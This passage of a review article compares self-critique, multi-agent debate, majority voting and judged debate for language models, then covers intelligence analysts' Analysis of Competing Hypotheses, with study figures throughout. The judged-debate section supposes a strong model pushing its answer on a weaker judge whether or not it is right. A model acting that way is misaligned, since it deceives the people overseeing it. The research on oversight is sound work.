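In the first stage, one model argued that the defect was real and two were told to disprove it. The attackers saw only the claim, so that the advocate's reasoning could not sway them. A candidate advanced to the second stage if the advocate made a plausible case and neither attacker could refute it from the code. The second stage used two advocates and three attackers. One attacker received the full case so far, another received only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, received a selective summary.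 The third stage was a practical test where possible. Finally, a model from a different family reviewed the remaining candidates, again with very little background.

Reviewers eliminated about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. The first stage removed about 63% of them, and the second about 42% of the rest. Agarwal worked out these figures afterwards, because the procedure had changed along the way. Reviewers using the settled version on two projects eliminated 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

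These figures show how strict the reviewers were, but not how often they were right. Outside experts accepted many of the surviving reports, which is better evidence, but nobody counted how many real defects the reviewers rejected. They unanimously rejected at least one, which survived only because a person overrode them and because another model, given a different task, found what they had missed.

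The opposite mistake occurred in an early review of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Agarwal had more than 80 models working on the project, and all ten reviewers assigned to one alleged flaw confirmed it, including a senior one responsible for settling disputes. (Agarwal also says all 80 or more endorsed it, but the detailed account gives ten.) A fresh copy of the model then compiled the software and ran three test cases. The behaviour the flaw depended on did not occur, so the flaw did not exist.

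All the reviewers had relied on the same false assumption about how the software behaved. Adding more reviewers could not expose the assumption because they shared it, but running the software did not depend on it. Agarwal then made practical testing a required stage. Tests can also be wrong. In a later project, one test program measured its own calculation instead of the library's behaviour and falsely confirmed a defect.

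Using a different model family helped somewhat. The final critic eliminated about five candidates that had passed the earlier stages. In one project, it also found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the original family had approved. But Agarwal ran the campaign alone, with expert knowledge, and never tested the procedure with individual parts removed. We can't tell how much of the filtering came from the instructions to attack, how much from hiding information, and how much from Agarwal's own decisions.

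### A list of faults or a rewritten answer

False alarms do much less harm when someone checks the flagged answers before changing anything. In the example with 10 wrong answers, a person who checks the 25 flagged answers finds 7 of the 10 errors without reading the other 75. If each check takes a minute and each missed error wastes an hour, 25 minutes of checking saves seven hours. With these numbers, checking the flagged answers is worthwhile whenever a missed error wastes more time than about 3.6 checks take. But the person still can't assume the unflagged answers are right, since 3 of those 75 are wrong.

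This is a good argument for harsh review where mistakes have serious consequences. Asking directly for errors can also find more of them than asking for general comments. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 struggled to find errors planted in 13 papers when asked to review the papers, but did better when asked to look for errors.

When a model rewrites its answer straight after criticising it, nothing filters out the criticisms that are wrong. In Zhang's tests, prompting models more forcefully to switch answers added more errors than corrections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored worse at Codenames after replacing nearly all its clues.

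Making the model less likely to change its answer does not solve this. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but the instruction had no measurable effect on its harm or recovery rate. Adjusting the model's internal activity stopped it from giving up right answers, cutting the harm rate from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the recovery rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee ran both tests with short replies or none, so a model with room to reason might do better.

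Jin and Chen suggest treating the model's rewrite of a program as a proposal to be tested. Their method runs both the original and the rewrite against tests, some of them written from the requirement. If the original passes and the rewrite fails, the model's criticism was probably wrong, and the original can stay.

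## Does debate between models do better than a vote, and does it help a judge?

A model can also compare its answer with others instead of criticising it in isolation. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They reported that it beat a single answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at doing arithmetic, answering factual questions and writing biographies.

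At the start of a debate, each copy (or agent) answers without seeing the others' answers. Each agent then receives the others' answers and reasoning, and keeps or changes its own answer. This can repeat for several rounds, and then the agents vote.

Suppose three agents work on the earlier question about what the café will pay for its rolls. Two answer $32 and the third answers $30. In the second round, the third agent reads that the bakery doesn't split packs and changes its answer to $32. The debate corrects that agent's error, but a majority vote after the first round would also have given $32.

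Comparing a debate with a single answer therefore counts the gain from voting as a gain from discussion. The debate also uses more computation, since three agents debating for three rounds write nine answers.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

To separate the effect of discussion from that of voting, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks and then debate them. They scored a vote over the answers before and after the debate. They tried nine versions of debate, which differed in length and in whether each agent read all the other answers, some of them, or a response that a central agent had put together.

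In Choi and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best version of debate and 76.9% with the plain vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote scored higher even though the comparison favoured debate. The debate figure for each model is the best of nine versions, picked after the fact, and that version produced fifteen answers per question, while the vote used five.

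However, Qwen's result depends heavily on one benchmark, arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best version of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.3 points when arithmetic was excluded. The results are good evidence that debate adds little to a vote, but weaker evidence that it does worse.

Results were similar for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which was tested on two benchmarks. It scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with the best debate on grade-school math, and 86.7% with either on everyday reasoning.

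### Why discussion may leave the odds unchanged

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of debate does not help on average. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the agent's total count. After each round, the agent raises each answer's count by the number of agents that gave it.

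Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads answers from five agents with the same beliefs. On average, three of the five answers will be right and two wrong, so the agent's expected chance of being right is now:

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 9 / 15 = 60%

A single round can still change the agent's belief. Five right answers would raise it to 11/15, or 73%, and five wrong ones would lower it to 6/15, or 40%. But the expected belief after a round equals the current belief, whatever the starting counts, as long as the other agents are on average as likely to be right as this one. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because the expected amount after each bet is the amount before it.

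The proof is about what each agent believes, and the effect on the final vote can be worse. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If discussion first brings them all to the same answer without making them more accurate, the vote is right only 80% of the time. This may partly explain Qwen's results on arithmetic. A single agent was right 81% of the time, but the team scored 67% after three rounds in which every agent read every answer. Because the team did worse than a single agent, some of the discussion probably also drew agents away from right answers.

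The proof depends on every answer counting the same, however good the argument for it. This assumption fails if right answers are easier to defend. Suppose each right answer adds 1.5 to its count and each wrong one adds 1. After reading three right answers and two wrong ones, the agent in the example would be right 10.5/16.5 of the time, or about 64%. If wrong answers were more persuasive and the weights were swapped, the figure would fall to 9/16, or about 56%. So the proof does not rule out useful debate, but for debate to help, the agents have to recognise better arguments instead of just counting answers.

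The experiments showed little sign of this, with the agents' average accuracy staying roughly flat from round to round. Choi and colleagues then tried steering Qwen's agents towards the majority. In one version, an agent kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in another it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither averaged more than 76.3%, just under the plain vote. Preventing agents from changing an answer once it was right raised the average to as much as 83.6%, but that requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

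### Tests with equal budgets

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, so that both methods used the same number of answers. They tested 23 open models with up to 109 billion parameters. Across arithmetic, grade-school math, academic questions and common sense, the models averaged 80.4% alone, 84.4% with debate and 84.8% with voting. The difference between debate and voting was reliable only on common sense, where voting scored 2.3 points higher. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because the agents had to read one another's answers.

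Agents corrected wrong answers almost twice as often as they made right answers wrong (7.6% of cases against 4.0%). They could have done this without being good at judging arguments, because when most first answers are right, agents that just join the majority will also correct more answers than they get wrong. A vote gets the same benefit without any discussion.

Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the models read one another's answers, then stayed flat through the fifth round.

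Ferreira and colleagues found that debate scored 0.06 points below voting when they gave the models more room to reply. The gap was 1.8 points at first, when the growing transcript left some models that reason at great length no room to answer, and their empty replies counted as wrong. Other reports of debate doing badly may have the same problem.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether the content of other agents' reasoning matters in a debate. Ten agents, all copies of one small model, answered each problem and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In one control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead, and in another they saw only their own previous answer. All three procedures ended with a vote.

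| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
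| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

(GSM-Hard puts large, unusual numbers into grade-school math problems. MMLU-Hard has questions from five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic.)

Debate was reliably worse than the better of the two controls for Qwen and Ministral, while Llama's differences could be due to chance. In five of the six rows, reasoning about unrelated problems helped more than reasoning about the problem at hand. The unrelated reasoning may have helped by showing useful arithmetic steps or a clear layout, as Bertalanič and Fortuna point out, but the relevant reasoning should have offered those too.

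Accuracy in the last column tended to rise from round to round, as it would if self-correction worked. But those figures also come from ten agents voting, so part of the gain over one answer comes from the vote. Replies on GSM-Hard also had a 350-token limit, so a second pass gave the models more room to work.

In the debates, agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, with the highest rate for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. A vote also follows the majority, but it has fewer independent answers to count when agents conform beforehand. In the Qwen test, average agreement among the agents was 90.1% with debate, compared with 81.7% when they revised alone. The debating agents were also six points less accurate.

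Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard probably has another cause, which may be the 350-token limit on replies. The reported totals for the third round work out to about 338 tokens per reply, so many replies may have been cut off before they reached an answer. This could explain why its agents lost 70% of their right answers after reading the others' reasoning, far more than in any other row.

### Choosing when to debate

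Debate could still be worthwhile on some questions if there were a way to identify them. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) looked for a way in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*. They compared a vote over three answers with a debate between two agents and a moderator, allowing each method up to 960 tokens of output. On MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate. The table splits the 300 questions by how much the three answers agreed. The number of correct votes is calculated from the reported percentages.

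| The three answers | Questions | Vote right | Corrected by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

Debate beat a vote only where all three answers differed. Its recovery rate was about the same in each group, between 25% and 28%. But when all three answers differ, there is no majority, so the vote was seldom right and, as in the earlier cases of the break-even condition, debate gained because it had few right answers to change to wrong ones.

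Using debate only for these three-way splits raised Llama's score from 43.7% to 45.0%. It also raised Ministral's score from 49.0%, its best result, achieved with a vote, to 50.7%. Both gains could be due to chance. Debate also used far more of its 960 tokens than the vote did, so the budgets were not really equal.

This rule misses every question on which the three answers agree and are wrong. Such questions made up 17 of the 47 that debate corrected for Llama. (Hu and colleagues put the share at 66%, which matches their counts only if split votes are included.) Hu and colleagues tried to find these cases by asking Llama to criticise its answer and then keep or change it. Llama chose to change all 127 unanimous answers, about half of which were right. The prompt had asked for a reason the answer might be wrong, and that alone may explain the result.

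Debate did much worse than the vote on grade-school math, where Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. The debate had to fit seven replies into 960 tokens, which left each agent little room for calculation.

### Where debate beat a vote

In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) report that debate beat a vote at inferring the attributes of products sold online, such as shape or material, from a photo and a title. Two copies of GPT-4o scored 87.9% with debate, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten separate runs. But the 87.9% matches the score from choosing the best number of rounds for each of the five product categories. The full five-round debate, which took ten calls like the vote, scored 86.8%, or about two more products right out of 1,610 than the vote.

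Two rounds of debate did better, scoring 87.4% with only four calls. This result is more promising, but the calls in a debate are longer, and testing several different numbers of rounds gave debate more than one chance to win. When GPT-4o debated a smaller, weaker Llama model, Llama improved, but GPT-4o often changed right answers to wrong ones.

The best results come from changing how debates begin and how agents weigh one another's answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and started the debate with five chosen to be as different as possible. They also trained the agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take the others' confidence into account. The training rewarded agents for answering correctly, and for giving high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones.

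Having agents give more weight to confident answers addresses the weak point in the martingale argument. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, this weighting gives right answers more influence than their numbers alone would. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round.

With both changes, debate beat a plain vote in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by about two points. The largest gain was 7.1 points, from 54.8% to 61.9% accuracy, for Qwen2.5-7B on formal logic. Training the agents to pick the best answer without using confidence did worse in 15 of the 16 combinations, so using confidence seems to help.

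But these debates use much more computation than the vote they beat. Five agents answering over five rounds write 25 answers, and the varied start adds five more. The training may also have improved individual answers. A fairer test would compare the debate with a vote over 30 answers from the trained model.

The varied start needs no training, but its results were mixed. It beat the vote in 11 of 16 combinations, but lost by more than two points with both models on the full MMLU, the broadest benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also found that ordinary debates helped more when the first answers differed more, though the correlations were only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. They are statistically significant because there were over 26,000 debates, but they are almost useless for predicting whether a particular debate will help.

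Calibrated confidence is also hard to get without training. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the agents in *The Cost of Consensus* were extremely overconfident under every procedure, and that debate made their stated confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

### Debate in front of a judge

In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The aim here is to improve the judge's decision, so the debaters don't need to learn anything from each other.

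Researchers usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about long passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They held each debate twice, with the debaters swapping answers, to cancel out any preference the judge had for one position on the page. Debate made weaker judges more accurate, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

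Stronger consultants had the opposite effect. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate. This happens because consultancy requires the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will therefore be right half of the time, and a more convincing consultant pushes the judge closer to that 50%.

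Beating consultancy is therefore a weak test of debate, since a judge might do better by ignoring the consultant and answering the question directly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included that comparison and extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

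*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also compares debate with consultancy on disputed factual claims. Debate did better with all five kinds of judge, by up to 19 points. The most accurate judges, language models playing human characters that the debaters knew about, were right 78.5% of the time with debate.

#### Why hidden information matters

Suppose the question is whether a character in a story sold her house, and the judge can't see the story. One debater quotes a line where she signs a contract with a buyer. The other quotes a later line where she tears it up. The judge can now answer, because each debater had a reason to find the evidence the other left out. A consultant arguing that she sold the house would quote only the first line.

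Something similar happened in a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which people acted as consultants. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

If the judge can read the story too, the debaters' quotations are less useful, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from giving the judge evidence, not from helping the judge check an answer. This matters for self-critique because a model criticising its own answer normally has no text that it didn't have when it wrote the answer.

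### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden information. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the strong model argued for its own solution without a critic. The comparison was fairer because no model had to defend an answer it would have rated as wrong.

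The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score averages two F1 scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for wrong ones. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of the debates it judged correctly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 98% |
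| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 53% |

(The last two differences could be chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.)

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic wrote. We can't tell which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs and each met either both conditions or neither.

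Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later exchange of arguments made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique helped about as much as a debate. The critique mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted, without making them reject many more correct ones.

This is encouraging evidence for criticism by a second copy of a model, but the model that improved was a weaker judge. After reading the critic, the successful judges came within three points of the critic's own accuracy. Someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. The debate is useful when there is reason not to trust the critic, for example if the strong model might try to get its answer accepted whether or not it is right.

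#### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested debate on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific and technical developments, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in service. The debaters knew more than most of the judges but had no text that was hidden from them. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

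People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while people who talked to a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant. But judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group's final score is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

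Combining judges' votes helped more. When small groups voted after the debate, giving more weight to confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups that discussed the debate did not become more accurate, scoring 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the commercial models already knew a lot about the topics, so they had less to learn from the debaters than the people did, and they started with more right answers that a debate could change to wrong ones.

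### Real disagreement and new information

Discussion among AI judges helped when the panel included different models. Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false belief about the topic into each judge's instructions, then had the judges discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In panels drawn from five different models, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

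The difference lay in what happened to judges in the minority. In the panels of identical models, minority judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but abandoned a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Different models are less likely to share the same errors, so a colleague's objection is more likely to contain something a judge has missed. (The mixed panels also had different characters to play and included stronger models, so variety may not explain the whole effect.)

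Telling copies of one model to think differently is a poor substitute for real disagreement. Ferreira and colleagues gave their agents contrasting characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and accuracy fell compared with ordinary debate. Three nearly identical characters did more harm, lowering accuracy on common-sense questions by 7.3 points. But more contrast between the characters did not make the agents' first answers differ more.

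Teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Even so, debate in three-model teams scored 88.4% on average, compared with 89.4% for a vote over nine answers from the same models. Voting can benefit from differences between models without any discussion.

Agents can share evidence in a debate but not in a vote. If only one of five agents has read the passage that settles a question, the other four can outvote that agent. In a debate, the agent can quote the passage, and the others can check whether it supports the answer.

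## Did structured techniques make intelligence analysts more accurate?

Intelligence agencies told analysts to check their own reasoning with structured analytic techniques years before anyone asked a language model to critique itself. Researchers have since tested one of these, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), several times, and most tests found no gain in accuracy.

### Where the techniques came from

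Former intelligence officers devised most of the techniques, according to the US National Academies, and the work goes back to Richards Heuer of the CIA. Heuer was concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and to play down other evidence. He thought analysts needed a procedure to make them consider alternatives.

The techniques were optional at first, but that changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government had justified partly with mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Some of that intelligence came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his claims about a biological weapons programme. The agencies argued over details, such as what Iraq wanted with some aluminium tubes, but nobody wrote a paper weighing different explanations of Saddam Hussein's behaviour.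 The agencies also failed to notice that some of the evidence that fitted their view fitted other views too. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring analysts to use structured techniques, and Britain made similar reforms.

A US government guide sorts the techniques into three types, as Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) explain in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Analysts use diagnostic techniques, such as ACH, to make assumptions and arguments explicit. They use contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, to challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques to think of other possible outcomes.

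The agencies adopted the techniques because they seemed sensible. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a known flaw in human thinking and appears to work. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called ACH "a surprisingly effective, proven process". But in 2009 he noted that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or the money to test the techniques systematically.

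### How ACH works

Suppose a foreign radar station stops transmitting. An analyst thinks of three explanations: the station is down for planned maintenance, its equipment has failed, or the army has moved the radar. The analyst makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence, then rates how well the evidence fits each explanation, one row at a time, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

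| Evidence | Planned maintenance | Equipment failure | Radar moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The station stopped transmitting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technicians arrived with spare parts | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Nobody issued the usual notice of maintenance | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| The equipment passed an inspection last week | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Only the negative ratings count towards the total. Equipment failure has the least evidence against it, so ACH ranks it as the most likely explanation.

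The first row, the station's silence, rightly makes no difference to the ranking, even though it may be what alarmed the analyst. Suppose the analyst initially gives the three explanations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the station would go silent 90% of the time under any of them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. This gives 45%, 27% and 18%, which are again 50%, 30% and 20% of their total.

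The spare parts are more useful. If technicians would bring them 60% of the time for maintenance or a failure but only 10% of the time for a move, the same calculation gives 30, 18 and 2, or 60% for maintenance, 36% for a failure and 4% for a move. Evidence that is consistent with every explanation can still be informative if it is much more likely under some explanations than under others.

In ACH, analysts remove rows that don't help separate the explanations, then add up the ratings again. They also check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, report how the explanations rank, and list future events that would change their minds.

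The scoring rule discards information. In the example, maintenance and a move tie at −2, even though the spare parts strongly favour maintenance. Adding up all the ratings would put maintenance at 1 and a move at −1. ACH also gives no guidance on base rates, or how common each explanation is to begin with. If nine out of ten earlier silences had been for planned maintenance, the analyst should consider that, but the table has no place for it.

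The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. This idea works for a claim such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. It works less well for questions about particular events, because a single item of evidence rarely rules out an explanation. For example, the maintenance notice may be missing because someone forgot to issue it.

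### The first experiments

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early test in 2000. Analysts at military intelligence centres worked on two problems, each with fewer than 20 items of evidence, and some of the analysts used a structured method of testing hypotheses. The method markedly improved accuracy on one problem and had little effect on the other. Folker concluded that intelligence analysis would benefit from more structured approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), but a marked improvement on one of two problems is weak evidence for that conclusion.

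*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004) reports a study with more evidence, in which Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 employees of a research company 60 items about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The three possible causes were that a crew member had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that a sailor had planted a device. Half of the participants learned ACH and filled in its table as they read. The evidence came in four rounds, and the early rounds favoured two of the causes over the third.

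Nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias instead. They calculated how strongly people's confidence in a cause after one round correlated with how much they thought the next round's evidence supported it. A correlation of zero would mean no bias.

| | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
| People with no experience as analysts | 0.77 (5 people) | 0.19 (7 people) |
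| People with experience as analysts | 0.18 (7 people) | 0.30 (5 people) |

ACH seemed to help people with no experience. Among the experienced analysts, for whom Heuer had designed it, the difference could easily be due to chance. They also showed less bias to begin with, so there was less for ACH to correct.

These groups are tiny, and the analysis counted each person's repeated ratings as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. People using ACH also rated each item of evidence as they read it, while the others rated all 60 items at the end.

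ACH also changed how people misread items that the researchers considered neutral. When people without ACH misread one, they usually took it as support for a cause (61 times out of 78). People with ACH were about as likely to count it against a cause as for one, but they misread neutral items at least as often.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a later experiment, which used a problem with a right answer. Analysts at a British intelligence organisation tried to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. A randomly chosen half received half a day of ACH training before the task, and the rest received it afterwards. Most of the 50 analysts were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience.

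The analysts knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also had twelve facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are independent, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% that he came from each tribe, so the third is the most likely, although the fourth is the largest.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
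|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(The smaller totals leave out people whose answers or working the researchers couldn't score.)

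The analysts who used ACH did more of the checking it prescribes, but they chose the right tribe about as often as those who didn't use it. Neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The ACH group was also much less likely to use the sizes of the tribes, which aren't part of the technique.

Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group counted just the evidence against each tribe, as they had been taught, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts apply it after a normal training course. It was probably sensible for them to depart from the rule, since the rule discards useful evidence.

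The control group also had structured instructions, which told analysts to consider how likely every tribe was, name the most informative facts and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Without any training, 14 of the 25 drew a table with the same layout as ACH's. The study therefore compared ACH with a short prompt that asked for much of the same thinking, and ACH might have compared more favourably with analysts who had no such prompt.

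#### The analysts' probabilities

The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Two of the researchers and another colleague compared these with the correct values. The ACH group was off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe and the control group by 21. The difference could be due to chance. The plausible effects of ACH ranged from reducing the error by about 2 points to increasing it by about 11, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

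Many of the probabilities were impossible. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% on average with ACH and 154% without it, though this difference could also be due to chance.

The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. In the control group, people who rated the facts well were clearly more accurate about the tribes, but in the ACH group they were hardly any more accurate. This may be because analysts using ACH look at one fact at a time across all the explanations and then combine the results with a crude rule. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in language models, which sometimes wrote a correct check and then did not use it.

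#### Correcting and averaging the answers

The researchers also tried to improve the probabilities after the analysts had finished. First they adjusted each person's four figures to the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each would fall by five points. The adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each figure by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 13 points.

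Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging the figures of only two or three analysts gave most of that benefit.

These gains are less impressive than they sound. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, so the adjustment only brought the typical analyst to about the level of an uninformed guess. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because averages move towards the middle. The better evidence for averaging is that larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't happen with random answers. Averaging kept what the analysts had in common and cancelled some of their individual errors, as a majority vote does with language models.

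Some evidence also comes from real forecasting. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that US analysts' forecasts in a classified prediction market were substantially more accurate than forecasts produced in the usual way on the same questions. The market combined the analysts' estimates and showed them the result, so they could also learn from one another.

### Later tests

Critics could object that real analysts seldom receive exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave vaguer evidence to 227 Canadian graduates, none recruited as analysts. The evidence concerned six graffiti suspects, each either a gang member or a street artist. It consisted of a background check that found one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with NATO-style reliability grades.

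These cases had no right answers, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments were consistent. Before seeing the cases, each person had stated what probability was implied by a word such as "likely" or by an informant's grade. Karvetski and Mandel put those figures into Bayes' theorem and compared the results with the person's later judgments.

People who used ACH were no better than people who used no technique at agreeing with their own earlier figures or giving probabilities that added up to 100%. Three of the cases were mirror images of the other three, with the gang member and the street artist swapped, so a consistent person would have given matching answers. Answers to mirrored cases differed by an average of 22 points in the ACH group and 18 in the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

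People who used ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. If someone considers an informant's claim no better than a coin toss, it should favour neither explanation. In their ACH tables, people still rated such claims as favouring whatever the informant had said, about a third as strongly as claims they considered certain.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people playing the part of analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. After using ACH, their probabilities were less consistent and the group's averaged judgments were less accurate. Participants also tended to count two items of evidence as separate support even when one always accompanied the other.

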